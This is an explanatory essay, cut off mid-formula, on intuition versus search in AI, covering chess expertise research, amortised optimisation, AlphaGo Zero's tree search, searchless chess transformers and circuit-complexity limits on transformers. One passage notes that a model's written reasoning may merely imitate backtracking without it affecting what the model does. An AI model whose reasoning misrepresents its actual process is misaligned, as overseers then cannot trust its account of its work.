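# Intuition and Search in AI: Can Transformer Models Do the Creative Search That Agents Need?

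## What is the difference between intuition and search?

Intuition and search are two ways of getting from a problem to an answer. Intuition produces an answer directly, without comparing alternatives, using skill learned from many earlier problems. Search generates candidate answers or partial steps, evaluates them, and uses the results to decide what to try next, backtracking when an attempt fails. Artificial intelligence researchers have worked with both since the 1950s. The difference matters for large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, because people now give them tasks with many steps, such as repairing software or proving theorems. Nearly all of these models are built on one type of neural network, the transformer. Some of the tasks have solutions that resemble earlier ones, while others require a solution that nobody has found yet.

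### One puzzle, two methods

In the 24 game, a player gets four numbers and must combine them to make 24, using each number exactly once and only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Given 4, 6, 9 and 9, a practised player sees almost at once, without trying anything else, that 4 × 6 is 24 and the two nines cancel, so the answer is 4 × 6 + 9 − 9.

A beginner might start by adding the nines, which leaves 18, 4 and 6. Adding 18 and 6 gives 24 but leaves the 4 unused. Adding 18 and 4 gives 22, and the 6 then leads to 28 or 16. No combination of 18, 4 and 6 makes 24, so the beginner has to return to the original four numbers, which programmers call backtracking. Subtracting one nine from the other leaves 0, 4 and 6, which easily make 24. Both players end with the same expression, so one cannot tell from the answer alone which method produced it, and the same is true of every correct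 answer from a language model.

The beginner's method works here because the puzzle is small. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair yields at most six results, so there are at most 36 first moves, then 18, then 6, or 3,888 sequences in all. A computer can try them all in a moment. Larger problems have too many sequences for this. With 30 options at each step, roughly what a chess player faces in the middle of a game, four steps give 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 sequences. Ten steps give about 590 trillion, and a program that tested a million sequences a second would need almost nineteen years to try them all. If guidance cuts the 30 options to the three most promising, four steps give only 81 sequences and ten steps give 59,049. But the solution may depend on one of the 27 options discarded at each step.

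### Heuristic search and the chess master's eye

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of artificial intelligence research, made guided search the centre of their theory of problem solving. On their account, stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. In chess, it is simple to test for checkmate and to generate legal moves, but nobody has a generator of winning moves. Their heuristic search hypothesis, from the mid-1970s, held that an intelligent system therefore generates structures and modifies them step by step until one passes the test. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing which structure to work on next.

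Newell and Simon did not think that more search meant more intelligence. To solve AX + B = CX + D for X, a competent student subtracts CX from both sides, subtracts B and divides by A − C. At each step the student compares the equation with its intended final form and removes one difference. Newell and Simon still count this as search, but the tree of possibilities has a single branch because the student knows which step to take, and it branches widely only when the solver lacks that knowledge.

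Some problems can be solved only by describing them differently. Suppose two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the remaining 62 squares must be covered with 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares. One could try arrangements for a very long time, or notice that the task is impossible because the missing corners have the same colour and every domino covers one square of each colour. Newell and Simon suspected that such an insight is itself the product of a search through possible representations of the problem, and they admitted that researchers had hardly explored it. Creative search, as the later sections use the term, is open in the same way, because it finds something both new and valuable in a space whose options nobody has listed in advance. The 24 game tests search but not creativity, since its 3,888 sequences can all be listed in advance.

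Chess gave psychologists a way to study the knowledge that keeps a person's search narrow. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but spend their time on good moves while weaker players work out the consequences of bad ones. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested how much a master, a good amateur and a beginner could take in at a glance. Each player looked for five seconds at a position from the middle of a real game, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, and then rebuilt it from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

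Chase and Simon concluded that the master perceives familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and that good moves come to mind along with them. Years of practice let players quickly perceive what they once worked out by slow deduction. This skill does not depend on remembering whole games. In a follow-up, the master recognised four of the nine positions but recalled those hardly better than the rest (83% of the pieces against 79%).

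Three players are weak evidence for a theory, and later work has qualified the result. The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled many such experiments and found that experts do keep a small but robust advantage on random boards. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* attributes this advantage to small familiar groups of pieces that survive the scattering by chance. This explanation refines the chunk theory more than it undermines it. The psychologist Dennis Holding raised a more serious objection, that the theory underrated search. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, replied that Holding's alternative lacked mechanisms that pattern recognition could supply. In their view, players use recognition to find the few moves worth searching. In a 1992 text quoted in UC Irvine lecture slides, Simon had already written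 that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

### System 1, System 2 and where the analogy fails

Daniel Kahneman popularized a broader version of this contrast. In *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from his writing published in Scientific American, he adopts the terms System 1 and System 2 from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. System 1 operates automatically and quickly, with little effort and no sense of voluntary control. System 2 directs attention to mental work that requires it, such as multiplying 17 by 24.

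How far to trust a person's intuition depends on where they learned it. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, concluded that one has to judge how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. This applies fairly well to machines too, because a network that learns from examples can learn only the regularities those examples contain.

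The rest of the analogy fits AI less well. Kahneman's criteria for System 1 and System 2 concern what thinking demands of a person, though writers on AI often equate the two with a model's immediate answer and its long written reasoning. In remarks published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he named automaticity as the defining feature of fast thinking, and effort and deliberate attention as the main characteristics of slow thinking. These criteria don't determine whether the thinker compares alternatives. Most people multiply 17 by 24 using a procedure from school, which takes effort but no search, while a chess engine searches millions of positions without anything resembling effort.

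The word "system" is also misleading, because it suggests two separate parts. A language model that writes out its reasoning uses the same network in the same way to produce every word of both the reasoning and the answer. A long text from a model may therefore contain a real search, a fixed procedure, or a fluent imitation of someone thinking hard, and we can't tell which from its length.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

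A distinction from statistics fits machines better because it concerns computation rather than effort or consciousness. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a 2022 post written for his work at the AI company Conjecture, Beren Millidge separates two kinds of problem solver. A direct optimiser computes the best response to each problem when it encounters it. An amortised optimiser has already learned, from solved problems, a function that maps problems to solutions, and it only applies that function. The term comes from accounting, where amortising a cost means spreading it over time. Learning the function takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over all the later uses, each of which takes little.

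In symbols, let x be the problem, y a candidate answer, A the set of available answers, and L a loss, a number that is low when the answer is good. The direct optimiser's answer g(x) is

`g(x) = argmin over y in A of L(y)`

In words: of all the available answers, return the one with the lowest loss. The minimisation starts afresh for each problem. For the amortised optimiser,

`g(x) = f(x; φ̂), where φ̂ = argmin over φ of E[ L(y, f(x; φ)) ], with (x, y) drawn from D`

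Here f is a neural network, φ stands for its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), D is a dataset of problems with recorded answers, and E takes the average over that dataset. This formula also contains a minimisation, but it happens during training and selects the parameters that bring the network's answers closest, on average, to the recorded ones. After that, solving a new problem only requires evaluating f and returning its output. For the 24 game, a direct optimiser would take A to be every expression that the four numbers allow and L to be the distance from 24, while an amortised one would have been trained on thousands of solved puzzles.

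A reader proposed this notation in the comments on the post. Millidge's own version comes from Bayesian inference, in which one estimates an unknown quantity θ from an observation x:

`θ*(direct) = argmin over θ of KL[ q(θ; x) || p(x, θ) ]`

`θ*(amortised) = argmin over φ of E[ L(θ*, f(x; φ)) ]`

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here, q is an adjustable approximation and p is the statistical model it has to match. The reader was confused because the second formula has a solution on the left, while the minimisation on the right selects parameters. The simpler pair of formulas keeps the idea and avoids this problem.

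Millidge classed almost all contemporary machine learning as amortised, particularly generative models such as language models. The difference between direct and amortised optimisation is clearest when computing power is unlimited. A direct optimiser then finds the best solution there is, while an amortised optimiser produces the best possible estimate of the solutions in its data. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves a research problem still open today. The training data contain no such book, only people's present speculation about the problem, so a better model of the data would only reproduce that speculation more faithfully.

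One commenter objected that this argument assumes a fixed dataset, whereas a system that learns by trial and error can use extra computing power to gather more experience, which may include solutions no person wrote down. This objection has become stronger since 2022, as laboratories now train language models this way. Millidge himself did not treat the division as absolute. He wrote that prompting a model to reason step by step draws out a very basic form of direct optimisation, and he noted that AlphaGo, the program for the board game Go, combined the two kinds.

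An amortised function might also contain a direct optimiser. Training keeps whatever parameters give good answers, and for some problems direct optimisation may be the best way to find them. Millidge considered this possible but thought the architecture of current networks made a powerful version hard to build. These networks run for a fixed number of stages, with no internal loop and no obvious support for branching.

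A commenter called this overconfident. He argued that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs, that the belief that it needs loops comes from the tradition of graph search, and that feed-forward networks (those without loops) can compute a surprisingly rich range of functions. He added that language models imitate goal-directed people quite well, which suggests that something close to search goes on inside them.

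This last point is the weaker half of the objection because, as another commenter answered, a model could have learned rules of thumb that lead to goal-directed behaviour without any search towards a goal. The point about architecture is harder to dismiss. A loop-free network could in principle score several candidates in parallel and pass on the best, but it cannot continue in a single run for as long as a hard problem requires. Experiments on actual networks are needed to find out how much search fits within that limit and whether training ever produces it.

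### How a language model works

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network represents each token as a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each transformer layer, attention lets every position in the text draw information from earlier positions, and then a small feed-forward network processes the result at each position. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. This run through all the layers is called a forward pass. A program then picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next pass.

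A network's activations are the numbers that pass between its layers, and researchers call a computation latent if it happens there and never appears as text. Later passes can use the activations at earlier positions, but information in a standard transformer only moves upwards through the layers. A result that emerges at the top can reach the bottom again only as a written token. This restriction matters for search because the network must write out the result of a long computation before it can start another full-length computation from it.

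A forward pass can still use information about later steps to choose the present one, which is called look-ahead. For example, when a model writes the "4" that opens "4 × 6 + 9 − 9", its activations may already carry information about the 6. Look-ahead is not search if it follows only one sequence of steps.

Most of a model's knowledge comes from next-token training. The training program gives the network a passage of text, compares its predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. This process, repeated over an enormous amount of text, is amortised optimisation in Millidge's sense, with the next token as the recorded answer.

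Developers can then have the model write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer and that the model can read as it continues. They can also train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts, each attempt receives a reward, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, mostly through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

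The reward often comes from a verifier, which is anything that scores or checks a candidate, such as a proof checker, a suite of software tests, the rules of a game, or another model. A verifier can serve either side of Millidge's distinction, as a commenter on his post illustrated. Reinforcement learning uses the scores during training, so that afterwards a single attempt is likely to be good. Rejection sampling leaves the model unchanged, generates many attempts at each new problem and keeps the best-scoring one, which uses much more computation when answering. It optimises directly, but it is not quite search as defined above, because the score of one attempt does not influence the next. Researchers measure what repeated attempts can achieve with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k independent attempts is correct. Pass@k counts a correct attempt even if only the answer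 key could have identified it.

The program that collects those attempts and calls the verifier is called a harness. It runs the model repeatedly, gives it tools and memory, and controls what happens to its outputs. An agent is a model in a harness that works towards a goal over many steps, acting in an environment and receiving the results of its actions. For example, a coding agent edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again.

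### Three places where search can happen

Search can take place inside a single forward pass. Given 4, 6, 9 and 9, the network would have to represent several combinations in its activations, evaluate them and select one before it produced a token. The output would show none of this, so researchers have to use theory to determine how much a given number of layers can compute, and measure and alter activations to find out what a particular network does compute.

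Search can also take place in the written reasoning. For example, the model writes that 9 + 9 leaves 18, 4 and 6, notes that these don't work, and starts again. Each token still comes from a pass of fixed depth, but the text keeps a record of the abandoned attempts, and the model can continue for as long as it has room to write. People can inspect this search, but a model can write "that fails, let me go back" because such sentences are common in its training data, whether or not the failure affected what it tried next.

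In the harness, ordinary program code does the searching. It can prompt the model for five first moves, use a verifier to score them, drop the worst, and prompt the model to continue the rest. A search certainly occurs, since a programmer wrote it, but this doesn't show that the model itself can search, because the harness can search thoroughly even with a model that only makes good guesses.

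## What do game-playing programs show about combining the two?

Board games give the clearest measurements of what intuition and search each contribute, because researchers can switch off a program's search and see how much weaker it plays. The best-known case is DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays Go, a game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had a policy network, which gave a probability for each possible move, and a value network, which estimated who would win from a position. Its search used the policy network to narrow the choice of moves and the value network to judge the positions they led to.

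AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, is simpler and stronger. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it learned entirely by playing against itself. A single network replaces AlphaGo's two. It is a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, rather than a transformer, but people now divide the work between network and search in the same way when they build systems around language models.

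### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

Given a position s, the network returns two things in one forward pass:

`(p, v) = f(s; θ)`

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, p lists the probability of each move, and v estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. AlphaGo Zero runs a Monte Carlo tree search rather than simply playing the most probable move. The search builds a tree of possible continuations through many short simulations. It is called Monte Carlo because older programs judged a position by playing random games from it. AlphaGo Zero uses the network's estimate v instead.

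Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it, and the program adds it to the tree, storing the probability of each move from there as that move's prior. The program then goes back up the path, adds one to the visit count of every move on it, and updates each move's average value. On the way down, the program chooses at every position the move a with the highest total of

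`Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where U(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))`

Q is the average value of the positions reached through this move, P is the move's prior and N is its visit count. The sum under the root is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and the constant c sets how much the program explores. The bonus U starts high for moves with a high prior and shrinks as the program visits them. If the program keeps passing over a move, its bonus slowly rises, because the total number of visits grows while the move's own count does not.

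A small example shows the effect. Suppose there are three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and c is 1. To keep the arithmetic short, let every position after A be worth 0.1, every position after B −0.1 and every position after C 0.5. In a real search these values would change as the tree deepened. An untried move has a Q of 0, and A goes first because all the bonuses are zero at the start and it has the highest prior. After ten simulations, the totals look like this:

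| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.6 × √10 / 9 = 0.211 | 0.311 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | −0.1 | 0.3 × √10 / 3 = 0.316 | 0.216 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 × √10 / 1 = 0.316 | 0.316 |

C narrowly gets the eleventh simulation. The network values the resulting position at 0.5, so C's total rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × √11 / 2 = 0.666, while A's is 0.321. C then gets every simulation through the thirty-ninth, which brings the visit counts to 8 for A, 2 for B and 29 for C. In competition AlphaGo Zero plays the move with the most visits, so it would play C here, although the network without search would have played A.

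### What search added in Go, and move 37

Silver and colleagues measured this difference in a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move. They used Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The raw network, which played its most probable move, was rated 3,055, and the same network with search was rated 5,185.

On that scale, the raw network would almost never beat the full program, but it was still strong. With a single forward pass per move, it came within 90 points of the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the European champion Fan Hui two years earlier, in 2015. That version used search and 176 graphics processors, and was rated 3,144 in the same tournament.

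The most famous example of search overriding intuition comes from AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. On move 37, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than professionals would normally play in such a position, and commentators at first suspected a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. David Silver, who led the project, said the policy network had put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in ten thousand. The network was first trained to predict human moves, so the low probability largely measured how unconventional the move was. The search chose it because the positions that followed scored well.

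The formula also shows why this doesn't happen easily. If C in the example had a prior of one in ten thousand, the program would need about a million simulations before it tried C. If A were worth 0 instead of 0.1, it would need about six thousand. Search can correct a low prior only if it runs enough simulations to try the move, or if the familiar moves look poor enough. AlphaGo Zero therefore mixes random noise into the priors at the start of each search during training, so that every move has some chance of being tried.

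AlphaGo's search in 2016 itself relied partly on intuition, so Move 37 does not show that calculation beats intuition in general. The search corrected a learned guess about which moves to consider by judging positions partly with the value network, an amortised function that estimates who is winning, and partly by playing games out quickly to the end.

### Turning search back into intuition

AlphaGo Zero's search also produces the lessons from which the network learns. In the example, the search turned priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into visit shares of about 0.21, 0.05 and 0.74. These shares become the target for the network's probabilities, and the winner of the finished game becomes the target for its value estimate. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce

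`loss = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) · log p(a) + λ · ‖θ‖²`

where z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise, π(a) is the share of visits that the search gave to move a, and λ is a small constant. The first term brings the value estimate closer to the actual result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the visit shares, and the third discourages very large parameters.

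After enough such examples, the network gives moves like C a high probability straight away. The next search starts with better priors, so it can spend its simulations on finer distinctions between moves, and its visit counts become better training targets. The search is the direct optimiser described in the previous section, solving one position at a time, and the network is the amortised optimiser, learning from those solutions. Unlike the examples in a fixed dataset, these solutions improve as the network does.

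In its first training run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, using 1,600 simulations for each move. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professional moves more accurately, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, and later preferred new variations of them. This supports the objection to Millidge's account that is based on systems that gather their own experience.

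Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and called it expert iteration. Tree search is the slow but strong expert, and a neural network is the apprentice that learns to imitate it. The improved apprentice then guides the next searches. The paper compares the network to System 1 and the search to System 2, which fits here because the two are separate parts.

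Anthony and colleagues used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, here nine cells wide. They first trained a network to imitate a plain tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move and judged positions by random play. Without searching, the network won 87 of 162 games against the tree search, so it played about as well as the search it imitated. When they used the network to guide the search, the combination won 97% of games against the plain version. The network roughly halved the search's speed, but its guidance improved play far more than extra simulations would have. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search would have given it a win rate of only 56% against the original version.

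The apprentice's training target also affects how well it plays. One network learned only which move the search had chosen, while another learned the share of search visits each move received, as in AlphaGo Zero. They predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. The visit counts show when two moves are almost equally good, so training can focus on positions where a mistake would do more harm.

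### Grandmaster chess without search

If a network can learn this well from search, a large enough network might not need to search at all. DeepMind extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), but the resulting program, AlphaZero, still searched at every move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a transformer could play without searching after it had learned from a chess engine that searches.

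A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to reproduce position estimates from Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program of the time. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in about 530 million positions, taken from 10 million games on Lichess. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken one copy of Stockfish more than 24 years. Given a position and a move, the transformer outputs a probability for each of 128 ranges of the chance of winning. To play, a program runs the transformer once for every legal move, usually about 30 times, and picks the move with the highest expected chance of winning.

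This procedure never examines the opponent's replies, but it does compare alternatives, so it isn't intuition in the purest sense. Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to predict Stockfish's top move directly. With equal amounts of training data, these were about 250 Elo points weaker than networks that scored every move. The gap may come mostly from their training data, which included only the best moves and didn't show how bad the others were.

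The large transformer reached a rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess in blitz, a fast form of chess. That is grandmaster level, though the rating is based on 174 games. Memorization cannot explain this rating, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. The transformer found the complete solution to 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search. Only 1.33% of the puzzles began from a position in the training set.

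Its Lichess rating was much lower, at 2,299, when it played mostly bots. Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The ratings of humans and bots may not be comparable, since the two groups rarely play each other. People also tend to resign in lost positions where a bot would play on. Finally, a chess master reviewing the games noticed occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely than people do.

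The fairest comparison is between the transformer and Stockfish, the program that produced its training data. In a tournament between programs, the transformer was rated 2,299 and Stockfish, with the time limits used to produce that data, was rated 2,711. With that 412-point gap, Stockfish should score about 91% of the available points in games between them. Making the network deeper may not close the gap, because in tests on smaller networks with a fixed number of parameters, performance stopped improving at around 16 layers.

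Some of the transformer's failures follow from its design. Its input includes the current board but not the earlier moves, so it cannot detect when a third repetition of a position is about to make the game a draw. It also plays aimlessly when it is winning easily. A mate in three and a mate in five both fall into the top band, and the network keeps no record of its plan, so it may switch from one mate to another until it loses the win. The researchers worked around this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the five best moves all scored above 99%. The 2,895 rating therefore reflects some help from search in finishing won games.

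In the same tournament, tree search still added 440 to 480 rating points in chess over the better of two methods without search. AlphaZero's network was rated 1,777 when it played its most probable move, 1,992 when it scored the position after each possible move, and 2,470 with 400 simulations of tree search. For Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses the same approach, the ratings were 2,292, 2,418 and 2,858. The gap of 2,130 points in Go may overstate what search adds there, because AlphaGo Zero's raw network played its most probable move without using its value estimates.

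Later work has improved searchless players but has not made search unnecessary. According to Ruoss and colleagues, ChessFormer, the Leela team's transformer adapted for chess, outperforms their own transformer at a similar size with less computation. Other researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside one of Leela's networks, so a program without external search may still plan to some extent within a forward pass.

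### Search outside the model and search written out

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a game-playing network that is closer to a language model, because it writes text instead of only scoring moves. The network is a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters and the same design as Google's Gemini models, trained entirely on games written out as text. Given a position and a move, it writes the new position, the legal moves, the chance of winning with each, and finally the best move. Without search, it plays chess at a rating of 2,923, about level with the searchless transformer of Ruoss and colleagues in the same tournament.

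In external search, an ordinary program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls the model to evaluate positions, much as AlphaGo Zero does. Unlike AlphaGo Zero's network, the model also applies the rules of the game, predicting the position after each move, so the search doesn't need a chess engine to track the board. If the model's output is malformed, the program marks that branch as worthless and avoids it.

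| Player | Estimated chess rating | Average time per search |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2,923 | – |
| With 100 simulations | 2,988 | 40 seconds |
| With 500 simulations | 3,131 | 187 seconds |
| With 1,000 simulations | 3,157 | 378 seconds |
| With 2,000 simulations | 3,209 | 729 seconds |

Searching with 2,000 simulations raised the model's rating by 286 points, and each search took twelve minutes of computing. Schultz and colleagues warn that the ratings are not accurate in absolute terms, because they are tied to blitz ratings and the searching versions could never play at blitz speed. The differences between versions are more informative. Conventional engines examine up to millions of positions per move, so the model improved considerably with a very small search.

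In internal search, the model carries out the search itself, without an outside program. The researchers wrote out search trees as text and trained the model further on them. The prompt sets how many moves to consider at each position and how many steps ahead to look. The model then writes the tree branch by branch, evaluates the final positions, works back to the start assuming that each side picks its best move, and gives its choice. In one example, the model's first estimates favoured a queen move to d6. After writing out its three best candidates one step further, it switched to a queen capture on g6, the only winning move.

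Playing strength rose as the model wrote larger trees. Schultz and colleagues plot rating against the number of tokens, but don't give a single figure to compare with the 286-point gain. The two gains would be hard to compare anyway, because in the tests of internal search the researchers stopped each game once one side had a decisive advantage, as the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions. The largest trees in these tests were also small, with four moves at each position and extending two steps ahead.

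Still, the result shows that a transformer can search in text and revise its choice based on what it finds. On 5,980 positions from real games, it produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time. But the researchers chose the algorithm, supplied worked examples of it and set the size of each tree. The experiment leaves open whether a model would develop such a procedure without those examples, or identify when a problem calls for it.

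### What does not carry over from games

AlphaGo Zero had perfect knowledge of the rules of Go, so it could list every legal move, calculate exactly what position would follow, and score a finished game without error. Tree search relies on these abilities thousands of times per move. It also relies on being able to abandon a line of play and return freely to the original position. An agent often can't go back after it has sent an email or deleted a file.

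Schultz and colleagues showed that a model can learn the rules for itself, but its chess training drew on 3.1 billion positions with 54.3 billion move values, all from the chess engine Stockfish. Most useful tasks have neither that many examples nor an engine to label them. The researchers say it is still an open question how to design a good value function for general conversation. A position in Go has a winner, even if it takes many moves to find out which player it is, but people may reasonably disagree about whether an essay or a research plan has succeeded.

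Mathematics and programming lie between these extremes. A proof checker can confirm a proof as reliably as the rules of Go determine a winner, and software tests can catch many errors in a program. DeepMind's later systems AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve depend on such verifiers. But a verifier that checks only finished work gives little guidance along the way, so the system still needs some way to judge whether an incomplete proof or design is worth pursuing.

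The available moves are different too. Move 37 was new and valuable, but it was one of at most 361 moves that the rules allowed, so AlphaGo only had to recognise its value. In a proof, the next step may be a definition that nobody has written down, and no set of rules lists such definitions for a search to work through.

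## How far ahead can a transformer look in a single pass?

The searchless chess transformer in the previous section judges each move in a single forward pass, so its fixed number of layers limits how much it can work out about later moves. Training may limit this further, because a network that could in principle carry out a long calculation may never learn to do so. Researchers have studied the layer limit mainly with proofs and the training limit with small experiments, and so far the training limit looks much tighter.

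### A fixed number of steps

Each transformer layer works on all positions in the text at once. A longer text or a wider layer adds parallel work but no sequential steps. If one step needs the result of another, it has to happen in a later layer. A network with 40 layers therefore has 40 rounds of attention for every token, however hard the problem is.

Complexity theorists describe this limit with Boolean circuits, which are sets of logic gates, connected without loops, that turn a string of input bits into an answer. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a constant depth as the input gets longer and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits can use majority gates, which check whether more than half of their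 inputs are 1. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that any problem a transformer can solve in a single pass is in TC0, as long as the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

TC0 circuits can count, sort and multiply long numbers, but most theorists think they cannot solve graph connectivity. A graph is a set of points, or nodes, some of which are joined by edges. The connectivity problem is to decide whether a path leads from one given node to another. Many search problems have this form. In a puzzle, for example, the nodes are positions and the edges are the moves between them.

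The doubt arises because any computation with a small memory can be redrawn as a graph. Each node is one complete state of the computer, each edge is one step of the program, and the program answers "yes" exactly when a path leads from the starting state to a "yes" state. If TC0 circuits could solve connectivity, they could therefore solve every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A constant number of parallel steps would then replace long sequential computations. Few theorists believe that this is possible, but no one has proved that it isn't.

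### What written steps add

A chain of thought removes the limit on sequential steps, because every written token allows another full pass. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed that a transformer of constant depth can imitate any Boolean circuit with T gates if it may write about T tokens, since it can write the output of one gate at a time and look up earlier outputs. Merrill and Sabharwal found that the model gains little if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If that number can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve essentially all of P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time bounded by such a power. Guhao Feng and colleagues studied school mathematics, including arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. A transformer of fixed depth would have to grow faster than any power of the problem's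 length to output the answers directly, but one of constant size can reach them by writing out the steps.

The claims about what a transformer cannot do in a single pass are weaker than the proofs of what written steps make possible, because they depend on unproven conjectures that some problems lie outside TC0. In October and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published AI-written proofs about several famous conjectures in complexity theory (discussed in a later section), but even the most relevant results leave open whether those problems lie outside TC0.

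One of them, VP ≠ VNP, concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes it as an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in the field. TC0 circuits work on bits. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not show that connectivity is outside TC0, because connectivity is already in P.

Another claim does concern ordinary Boolean circuits. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed it in a long OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication. If it is correct, a circuit that checks a list for duplicates needs at least n(log n)^a gates, where n is the size of the input and a is a positive constant. Independent specialists have not yet confirmed the proof. Even a correct proof wouldn't affect the conjecture about transformers,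 because TC0 circuits may use n² or n³ gates and can find duplicates at a small fixed depth by comparing all pairs at once.

The same wave of results gives a reason to treat such conjectures as tentative. Hundreds of papers rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logical problems take to solve. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* reports that OpenAI claims to have refuted it with a proof checked by Lean, a program for verifying mathematics.

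### How a few layers can look many steps ahead

Even if connectivity lies outside TC0, a 40-layer network may be able to look more than 40 steps ahead. TC0 describes what happens as problems grow without limit. For a problem of a given size, the layers can use a faster method than following one edge at a time.

Suppose a chain of edges leads from node 0 through nodes 1, 2, 3 and so on. After one layer, the network can store at each node which node comes next. In the following layer, it can look up what is stored at that next node, which gives the node two steps ahead. Another lookup reaches four steps ahead, and another reaches eight. About ten doublings are enough for a chain of 1,000 nodes, so the number of layers required grows only logarithmically with the length of the path. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) summarises theoretical work by Clayton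 Sanford and colleagues, which suggests that a logarithmic number of layers is both sufficient and necessary for determining connectivity.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, applied the same idea to depth-first search, which follows one path until it reaches a dead end, then returns to the last node with an unexplored edge and continues from there. The model writes down each node it visits, so the search takes many passes. Each pass only has to choose the next node, but to do so it must find the edges that leave the current node and exclude those that lead to nodes already visited.

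A single layer is very inefficient at this. The two ends of an edge are separate tokens in the prompt. When the model is at node 17, it needs the token for the far end of an edge that starts at 17, but before any attention has taken place, that token carries no information about where its edge starts. The last position would therefore have to receive information about essentially all the edges at once. Ma and Sojoudi prove that the layer's capacity, measured as the number of attention heads times the width times the numerical precision, must then grow with N², where N is the number of nodes. An attention head is one of several lookups that a layer performs in parallel. With two layers, capacity on the order of N log N is enough, because the first layer can copy the start of each edge to the position of its far end, and the second can then look up the right edge. For 1,000 nodes, ignoring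 constant factors, that is about ten thousand instead of a million. The one-layer limit follows from counting how many bits can reach the last position, so it doesn't depend on any conjecture about TC0.

More layers allow the model to look ahead before it commits itself to a branch. Ma and Sojoudi show that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can choose the next node by checking which nodes it can reach within a horizon of

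`h = 1 + 2^(k−3)`

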